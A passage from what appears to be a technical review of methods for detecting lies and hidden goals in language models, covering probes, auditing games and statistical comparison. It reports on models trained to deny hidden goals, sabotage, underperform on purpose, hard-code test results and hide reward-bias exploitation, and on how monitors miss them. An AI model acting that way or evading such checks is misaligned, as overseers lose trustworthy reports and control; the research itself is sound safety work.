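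| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes kept an AUROC of 0.75, so they still ranked most lies above most honest answers. Their balanced accuracy was lower partly because the researchers had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. The Apollo probe's threshold was evidently wrong for the models trained to lie.

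The cause of the drop also differed between detectors. When the researchers put the secret instructions about gender in the prompt of a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly, but the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. This suggests that fine-tuning weakened the Did-You-Lie probe.

The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained liars was 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly due to how they selected the lies, because they kept only those where the model's reasoning revealed its belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first detect its belief, which favours detectors that use the same evidence. A model that kept its plans out of its reasoning would be much harder for the judge to catch, but it would also have failed the verification.

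Thresholds can also distort published results. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported that the original Apollo probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold differently from how the paper described. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. Apollo Research had noted that the probe may partly detect text about deception instead of deception itself.

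### The more favourable results from FIBS

In October 2026, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI reported much better results with larger probes and more data (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026, *Telling FIBS*). They avoided some of the uncertainty about belief by training on "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict something stated earlier in the same conversation, as when an assistant reads a file and then misreports its contents. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations. They then tested whether the probes also detect "introspective" falsehoods, which nobody could identify from the conversation alone.

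Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They also tried a simpler probe that summarises how activations vary together across tokens. They score a reply by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probe's output for the answers "Yes" and "No".

On two sets of tasks in which AI agents secretly carried out a harmful side task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best text monitors, which read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger at a strict 1% false-positive rate on the second set, where the simpler probe flagged 73% of the steps taken after the sabotage began and the best text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged 35%.

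The text monitors couldn't see the agents' instructions, which contained the side task. The probes had an advantage because the activations depend on everything the agent has read. However, steps before the sabotage counted as negatives, which made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting the instructions.

The harder test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning text and compared denials of the real goal with honest denials of other goals. For their "self-report" baseline, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes", without using a probe.

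| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Discourages harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
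| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe and the model's own probabilities both had a median AUROC of 0.91, so the probe was typically no better. Its results don't show that the activations reveal beliefs that a follow-up question would miss, even though they look strong against a baseline of 0.5.

The Bird Labs model was trained to have its goal only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, so the same denial was true for free users. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise users and 2% of those to free users. Of these tests, this one comes closest to holding the words fixed while varying the belief. However, the true denials of the Bird Labs goal still tended to score higher than honest denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.75.

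### How far the test data explain the contrast

The AUROC of 0.987 and the balanced accuracy of 0.52 are compatible because they come from different tests. The agents were instructed to sabotage, much as the models in Cooney and colleagues' study were prompted to lie, and the probes did well in both cases. Both teams' probes did worse on lies that the model had learned in training.

The choice of score also exaggerates the contrast. At a 2% false-positive rate, the FIBS probe caught a median of 40% of the lies about hidden goals, which is a balanced accuracy of about

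$$\frac{0.40 + 0.98}{2} = 0.69$$

The Did-You-Lie probe's figure was 0.65. The thresholds aren't equivalent, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on each model's own honest answers, which should have helped their probe.

A real difference remained when Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the two methods on the seven shared behaviours, using honest answers to control questions as negatives. The median AUROC was 0.94 for their FIBS probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the more flexible design accounts for somewhere between half the gap and all of it. The rest could come from the training data, the test questions or the versions of Qwen, which the researchers didn't separate. In this comparison, the FIBS probe was also applied to the denials with the reasoning text still in place,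 and some of its advantage may have come from that text, which stated the hidden goal.

Uncertain labels make even a probe's failure hard to interpret, as the maths model shows. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe's AUROC was only 0.63 because the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal in that context. As evidence, they report that AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the model underperforming. A second method, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations, also did worst on this model, though it reached 0.80.

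The explanation is plausible, especially since the researchers had removed the reasoning before the probe read the denial. But a check had found that the reasoning behind each of these lies revealed the goal. If researchers can reclassify a lie the probe missed as a case where the model lacked the belief, the probe can hardly fail. They would need to decide what counts as belief before looking at the probe's score.

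Labels are a weak point in another FIBS test, which uses politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A Claude model labelled the answers, and the researchers used only those it rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81% to 92% of the answers. The truthful answers came from 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe could have succeeded partly by recognising topics. The labels also establish only whether an answer was false, so a model may have believed the false answers it gave.

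Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of FIBS is artificial. In November, FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in many fields. It tests new probes trained on these scenarios and how the FIBS probes perform on them as models grow. More realistic scenarios help show whether probes transfer, but researchers still need independent evidence of what the model believes whenever the context doesn't settle it. Lie detection is also narrower than deception detection because, as Anthropic points out, a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false.

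### A sentence that any truth probe gets wrong

Two broader objections apply even to probes that do well on these tests. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can be right about every sentence. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences. For example, a probe can't correctly score the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

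- If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong.
- If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong.

This works for any probe that must output TRUE or FALSE, linear or not, because English can describe the probe. Jansma tried it on a small Qwen model with a probe that was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary sentences. The probe's scores on self-referring sentences of this kind were scattered, although it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly.

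One reply to the liar paradox is to let truth come in degrees. If "This sentence is not true" has the value $v$, then $v = 1 - v$, so $v = 0.5$, and the contradiction disappears. Jansma answers with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". Any score below 0.5 would make that sentence fully true, which requires a score of 1, and any score of 0.5 or more would make it fully false, which requires a score of 0, so no score is consistent.

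The argument is sound, but it rules out very little that researchers need. A probe could be wrong about these sentences and right about every ordinary one. It could also leave them unclassified, since the argument only shows that a probe that classifies every sentence must make an error. The argument also applies only to probes for truth. A probe for belief only has to track what the model believes about the sentence, and the model may be mistaken about the probe's output.

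### Whether probes track likely answers

The other objection is a bigger problem for research on real models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that probes for correctness, safety and bias mostly track how likely the model is to give an answer. A model can express the same answer in many ways, such as "Canberra" or "It's Canberra". They call the set of all these continuations an answer basin, $\mathcal{B}_q(a)$, and its total probability the basin's mass:

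$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{B}_q(a)} P(y \mid q)$$

The hypothesis is that one direction in the activations, shared across questions, ranks answers by the probability the model gives them. If a model is asked for Australia's capital and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3, a probe along this direction will favour Sydney. Capable models usually give correct answers more probability, so the probe will look like a truth probe on most questions.

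To separate correctness from probability mass, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on correctly labeled pairs of answers. In one set of pairs the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and in the other it had much less. On the same new questions, probes trained on the first set beat a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's words, while probes trained on the second set did worse than the baseline. This held for four models on three datasets. Probes trained only to rank wrong answers by mass also picked out correct answers, and beat the baseline on two of the datasets.

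These results are strong evidence that answer mass is easy to read from activations and that ordinary truth probes can depend on it, but they don't show that the models have no separate representation of truth. A probe can use any feature that predicts its labels, and Yu and colleagues chose pairs on which answer mass predicted the labels perfectly. If a model is honest, its most likely answer may also be a reasonable measure of its belief, in which case a probe that follows "Sydney" has read that belief correctly.

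Lies provide a better test, because a liar is likely to give an answer it believes to be false. The models in this study had learned only to predict text, and the experiments didn't involve lying. The Bird Labs model isn't a clear counterexample, because the probe may have tracked the likely answer to the follow-up question. The model almost always denied its goal to both kinds of user, and the probe still distinguished the false denials from the true ones. But the probe read activations after the follow-up question, when the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.99.

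The two gender models fit this explanation less well. If the probe were only detecting the likely answer, its scores should have been closer to the self-report scores, but it scored 0.83 and 0.81 while the self-report scores were 0.96 and 0.97. A direct test would check whether the probe can still distinguish lies from honest replies for which the model gives the same probabilities to "Yes" and "No".

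## Testing methods on models with a known hidden property

Researchers can avoid much of the doubt about labels by training a rule, objective or habit into a model themselves. They then test whether an investigator who has not been told about it can find it. Training does not always produce the intended property, so Cooney and colleagues checked that their models held the intended beliefs. A rule about outputs is easier to verify than a belief because researchers only have to run the model.

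The investigator can be a person or another language model. If it finds the property while using an interpretability tool, the tool may still deserve no credit, because talking to the model might have been enough. Researchers therefore measure uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{success with the tool} - \text{success without it}$$

Everything except the tool has to stay the same, including the investigator and the number of questions it may ask. If an investigator identifies 60% of planted habits with the tool and 55% without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points.

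### Ten examples and a hidden decision tree

*Pando*, the benchmark from April 2026 that trains random decision trees into language models, controls how much a model's own words reveal about its tree. Its models are copies of Gemma 2 2B that answer yes or no to questions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five numeric. A tree of depth $d$ uses $d$ of the ten fields, so a tree of depth 2 might check whether a car is new and then whether it costs less than $50,000. The researchers kept only models that gave the tree's answer on more than 95% of test inputs.

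They trained the models under three conditions:

- no explanation, where the model learns only to answer yes or no
- faithful explanation, where it also learns to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off"
- unfaithful explanation, where it learns to give a reason from a different tree that shares no fields with the real one

With 20 models for each combination of topic, depth and condition, there are 720 in total.

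The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on the same ten inputs, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to the other 90 inputs. Held-out accuracy is the share on which it gives the model's answer. The field score compares the fields in the proposed rule with those in the tree:

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n + d}$$

where $n$ is the number of fields the investigator named, $c$ is how many of them were right, and $d$ is the number in the tree. An investigator that names two fields for a tree of depth 4 and gets one right scores $2/6$, or 33%.

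Two of the tools are attribution methods. One works backward through the model to compute how fast its preference for "yes" changes as each input word changes. The other, relevance patching, modifies this calculation to estimate how much each word contributed. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which words they favour. Circuit tracing follows contributions from one interpretable unit to the next. Pando also includes a baseline that uses no activations. The model continues its answer from the word "because", and the investigator reads the result.

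| Investigator's extra information | No explanation: accuracy / field score (%) | Faithful: accuracy / field score (%) | Unfaithful: accuracy / field score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 / 61.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 |
| Model's stated reason | 76.4 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 / 73.6 | 75.8 / 71.4 | 77.6 / 73.7 |
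| Logit lens | 74.6 / 62.1 | 72.8 / 60.4 | 75.5 / 65.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 / 63.2 | 72.0 / 58.2 | 74.9 / 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 / 60.2 | 70.7 / 57.0 | 75.5 / 65.6 |

When the model's explanations were faithful, asking for them worked better than any tool. When the explanations were missing or false, relevance patching worked best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders made almost no difference, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy by about two points in two of the three conditions.

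The tools helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, the investigator using relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the one without a tool in the conditions without a faithful explanation. The researchers also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. Its 78 attempts improved accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching, and it found no new source of useful information in the activations.

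### Finding the fields without predicting the answers

The two scores diverge as the trees get deeper. These are the results without explanations:

| Depth | Accuracy, relevance patching (%) | Accuracy, no tool (%) | Lead | Field score, relevance patching (%) | Field score, no tool (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 6.5 | 90.2 | 75.5 | 14.7 |
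| 3 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 6.4 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 3.6 | 56.7 | 34.0 | 22.7 |

At depth 4, relevance patching improved the field score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. Someone who looked only at output prediction would conclude that the tool had found almost nothing. The separate intervals for each method don't directly give the uncertainty of the 3.6-point difference.

Knowing the right fields isn't enough to predict the answers, because a tree of depth 4 has 15 decision points and 16 endpoints. Suppose an investigator somehow knew every field and every threshold, and only had to learn whether each endpoint means yes or no. If inputs reach the endpoints equally often, ten random examples would cover on average

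$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 48\%$$

of them. Guessing the rest would give an accuracy of roughly 74%. At depth 2, the same calculation gives about 97%. The ten examples therefore leave little room for good information about the fields to improve accuracy on deep trees.

The field score also needs a baseline. An investigator that always named all ten fields would score $8/14$, or 57%, at depth 4, the same as relevance patching. It would score only 33% at depth 2, so the leads on shallower trees are more convincing. At depth 4, a tool could raise the score partly by leading the investigator to name more fields.

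Pando also tests the tools more directly, by examining their numerical output without the investigator. For 80 car-buying models, the researchers used each tool's output to score the importance of each of the five two-valued fields. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depends on which field is being scored (colour or brand, say), how much more depends on the field's value, and how much more depends on whether the field is in the model's tree.

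| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active units | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Sparse autoencoder, units ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

More than half the variation in relevance patching's scores came from whether the model used the field. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which field was being scored, so the logit lens tended to favour the same fields regardless of the rule. Across all ten fields, both attribution methods separated fields in the tree from the others with an AUROC above 0.79, while sparse autoencoders performed at chance. This is good evidence that the attribution methods detect the fields the model uses, and that their lead doesn't come only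 from longer lists.

The setting is also unusually well suited to methods that assign importance to input words. Each field appears in the prompt as a few words, and the rule depends directly on those words, so their output is in the right form. The researchers acknowledge that this advantage might not extend to rules that depend on concepts the input doesn't name.

### A limit on what a tool can add

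Pando also includes a theorem about how much a tool can improve on evidence from outside the model. Let $D$ be the labelled examples, $V$ any explanation the model gives, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Call the accuracy of the best possible predictor $A_{\text{with}}$ if it can see the tool's output and $A_{\text{without}}$ if it can't. The theorem limits the difference:

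$$0 \le A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \le \sqrt{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)/2}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the tool's output and the answer, given everything else. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. If $\eta$ is the probability of "yes" given the evidence, its accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathbb{E}\,|\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. Adding $W$ changes this probability to $\eta_W$, and the gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of the change:

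$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta_W - \tfrac12\big| - \mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta - \tfrac12\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_W - \eta|$$

By Pinsker's inequality, each change is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. The average of that divergence is the mutual information.

If a tool's output adds 0.01 nats about the answer, the most an ideal predictor can gain is

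$$\sqrt{0.01/2} \approx 0.071$$

or 7.1 percentage points. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. The actual gain may be zero even when the tool is informative. If the evidence makes "yes" 90% likely and the tool changes that to either 80% or 100%, the best guess is "yes" in every case.

Pando concludes that any improvement from a tool must come from information beyond the examples and the explanation. This holds only for ideal predictors. A real investigator may overlook something in the ten examples, and a tool that points it out will help without adding information.

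The benchmark's own results suggest that a tool could produce uplift without using the model's activations. One baseline is a simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and combines their votes. It uses nothing from inside the model, only the examples and the fact that the rule is a tree. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, or 2.1 to 3.5 points above GPT-5.1 without a tool. In the unfaithful condition, relevance patching was only 0.2 points more accurate than the program. Giving the program's votes to GPT-5.1 would probably produce uplift, though they contain nothing from the activations.

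The theorem's lower limit of zero applies to an ideal predictor, which can ignore useless output. A real investigator can do worse with a method's output than without it, as GPT-5.1 did with circuit tracing.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the investigator can question the model freely and has to describe a hidden behaviour without knowing in advance what form it takes. This is closer to how a company might check a new model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game in 2025 in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward. Such games are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again.

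Later that year, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent also uncovered a model's hidden goal. Another held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate denials or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

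The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model in every run and has one extra tool in most runs. It makes ten guesses at the end and succeeds if any of them is right, which is a lenient test for common behaviours such as flattery. Each figure below is based on 16 attempts per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
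| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tool added 22.5 points without using the activations. The helper model generated a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results, and the same three tools were useless without this helper. The investigator never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

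Tools that use activations helped on only some models. On models trained on documents and taught to imitate denials, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

A failure in an auditing game may come from the investigator's mistakes rather than a flaw in the tool. One model writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found units for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. With another model, which criticises AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions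 about another model's activations). Uplift depends on both the tool and the investigator, so a stronger investigator could change the ranking.

These games also don't measure false alarms, because every model has something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models as controls. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, and two controls are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

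### Turning activations into text

The clearest uplift from reading activations in an auditing game comes from natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the error of the round trip:

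$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\big\|^2$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable largely because the two copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude. The verbaliser also produces false details. For example, it may name a source that a passage about Korean history never mentions. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring words.

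For the audit, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One is a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, the investigator had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases, not just notice the chocolate in its recipes.

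Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to the training data found the model's hidden property 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. Earlier agents had succeeded with sparse autoencoders only when those were trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents. The natural language autoencoder's training data didn't contain those documents.

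This is real uplift on a hard task, but three choices in the experiment may have contributed to it:

- The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held what the model had learned from the documents. When it mentions reward-model biases, it could be reading them from the activation or recalling them itself, much as a flexible probe can know a word's part of speech. An auditor who only wants the answer needn't care, but the result is weaker evidence about the activation. Feeding the verbaliser activations from the original Haiku would help separate the two.
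- The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a unit for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance would have no such guide to the right layer.
- They changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had judged that the old rules undervalued it, and they fixed the new rules before grading all the runs, but the change favours tools that provide this kind of evidence.

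The tool mainly helped the investigators connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

Critics object that planted properties are unlike natural ones. Researchers usually plant a property by briefly training a finished model on a single topic, which may leave unusually obvious traces. In AuditBench, for example, one model praises everything that Anthropic researchers do. When made to write the user's next message, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. A habit that emerged gradually from varied data might not leave such obvious traces.

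In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless habits in two small models of about a billion parameters each: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each. The most realistic method altered part of the data in a normal stage of training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards.

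A strong habit is easier to detect than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each habit appeared about equally often, nearly all within six percentage points of the most realistic version. Four interpretability tools still varied widely in how well they worked across training methods, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the habit and the base model. The most realistic version was usually among the hardest to detect. Retraining with the data in a different order had much less effect, although the researchers checked this only for the cake habit.

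They also passed the habits on by distillation, training a fresh model on the replies of a model that already had the habit. An activation oracle led an investigator to the right habit in 16.3% of cases for the distilled models and 41.1% for the directly trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training texts have an unnatural style which leaves a trace, while a distilled model learns only from its teacher's ordinary replies.

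These results strongly support half of the objection, that a tool's success rate on planted properties depends on how researchers planted them. A figure from a single training method therefore can't serve as the tool's general accuracy. The results don't establish how hard natural properties are to find, because distillation is also artificial and the models were tiny. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how often each model shows the behaviour. AuditBench already varies the training but doesn't match the strength of the behaviour across models, so some of its differences between models may come from differences in strength.

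### Experiments on behaviour nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had trained in on purpose (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, August 2026). They ran models on prompts that came mostly from real conversations, had Claude pick out surprising replies, and edited the prompts to see what caused those replies. For example, Gemma 3 27B said that a short piece of code produced random numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

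Each such experiment becomes a test question with a known answer. An investigator reads the conversation and a proposed edit, can consult a tool up to five times, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers counted a change of at least 50 percentage points as a yes and one of at most 15 as a no, and left out anything in between. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 questions about Gemma.

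| Extra information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's performance, and two made it much worse. Changing the number of consultations or the amount of text in each didn't help, and neither did a night of automatic prompt improvement. The results were similar for a second, smaller model.

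The investigators did take the tools' output into account. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus became more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

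Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted habit can show up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, and an investigator only has to notice it. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, so the investigator learns nothing new by finding it in the activations and instead needs to find how it connects to the behaviour.

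Karvonen and colleagues also question some of the natural language autoencoder's best-known successes outside auditing games. In one, the tool helped trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. They described four such behaviours to older Claude models without giving the causes. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. People who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models, but the test shows that these case studies also need a baseline without the tool.

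The contrast with auditing games may also come from a difference in the investigator's task, not only from whether someone planted the behaviour. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover an unknown property. Here it has the whole conversation and a specific hypothesis to judge, so a tool has less to add. Pando also asks investigators to predict a model's answers, and sparse autoencoders didn't help there either, even though the rules were planted. Gradients and relevance patching did help in Pando. These are attribution methods, which estimate how the input affects the output. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that describe activations, so their result leaves open whether attribution methods would help with natural behaviour.

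## Comparing two methods statistically

In *Pando*, the benchmark of planted decision trees, gradients raised the investigator's accuracy from 75.0% to 77.9%. The 2.9 points could be a real improvement, or luck in which models and test inputs the researchers happened to draw. A sound comparison takes these steps in order:

1. State the claim and choose a score that measures it.
2. Choose the unit of replication, meaning whatever a repeat of the study would draw afresh.
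3. Tune both methods with equal effort.
4. Make every choice, including the layer and the threshold, on data that the final test doesn't use.
5. Run both methods on the same units and compare them pair by pair.
6. Report an interval for the difference, not only the two scores.

### Choosing the score

Accuracy depends on a threshold, so it suits claims about decisions made at that threshold. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the cases, so it suits claims that the method picks up any information at all. A monitor that reads millions of replies needs a third score, the share of bad cases it catches at a low false-alarm rate. Measuring this takes many negative cases, because with only 100, a 1% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm.

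The choice between accuracy and AUROC matters a lot for activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier tests found that they performed close to chance on tasks such as detecting sycophancy. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes most of this poor performance to the threshold. Oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" regardless of the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

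Suppose that difference is −1, −2 and −4 for three sycophantic replies and −3, −5 and −6 for three honest ones. The oracle outputs "No" for all six because every number is below zero, so its accuracy is 50%. Yet the sycophantic reply has the higher number in eight of the nine pairings of a sycophantic reply with an honest one, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC for yes-or-no questions, and they are right when the claim is that the oracle extracts a signal. But this oracle's actual replies are only about as accurate as chance. To benefit from its AUROC of 0.83, a user would need labelled examples to set a better threshold.

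Open-ended answers involve a similar choice. When the oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of its answers were correct. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers for each item and kept only items where at least eight agreed. Precision rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained, so the filter removed more than half of the correct answers.

### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on how far the claim is supposed to reach.

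| Claim | Unit of replication |
|---|---|
| This trained probe beats that one on text of this kind | Test items, or whole prompts if several items come from the same prompt |
| This way of training a probe or oracle is better | Training runs with different random seeds |
| This tool helps people understand models of this kind | Models |

Choosing too small a unit of analysis makes a result look more certain than it is. *Pando*'s averages without explanations cover 240 models with 90 test inputs each, or 21,600 predictions. If every prediction were independent, the 2.9-point gain would be about seven standard errors above zero. But all 90 predictions for a model come from one rule written by the investigator, so if the rule is wrong, many of them fail together. With models as the unit, the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors above zero.

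Each seed requires another training run, so studies usually have few. Bauer and colleagues replaced the conversations used to train their oracle, and its average chance-adjusted score over three seeds on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.310. A 95% interval for an average over three seeds extends 4.3 standard errors either way, compared with about two for a large sample, because three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary.

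### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose method A gets 90% of 1,000 items right and method B gets 88% of the same items right. McNemar's test ignores the items on which both are right or both are wrong. If $b$ is the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The same two accuracies can fall on either side of that line:

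| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 60 | 110 |
| Only B right | 40 | 90 |
| Both right | 840 | 790 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 10 |
| McNemar's statistic | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| p-value | 0.046 | 0.16 |
| 95% interval for the difference, in points | 0.04 to 3.96 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

The interval comes from

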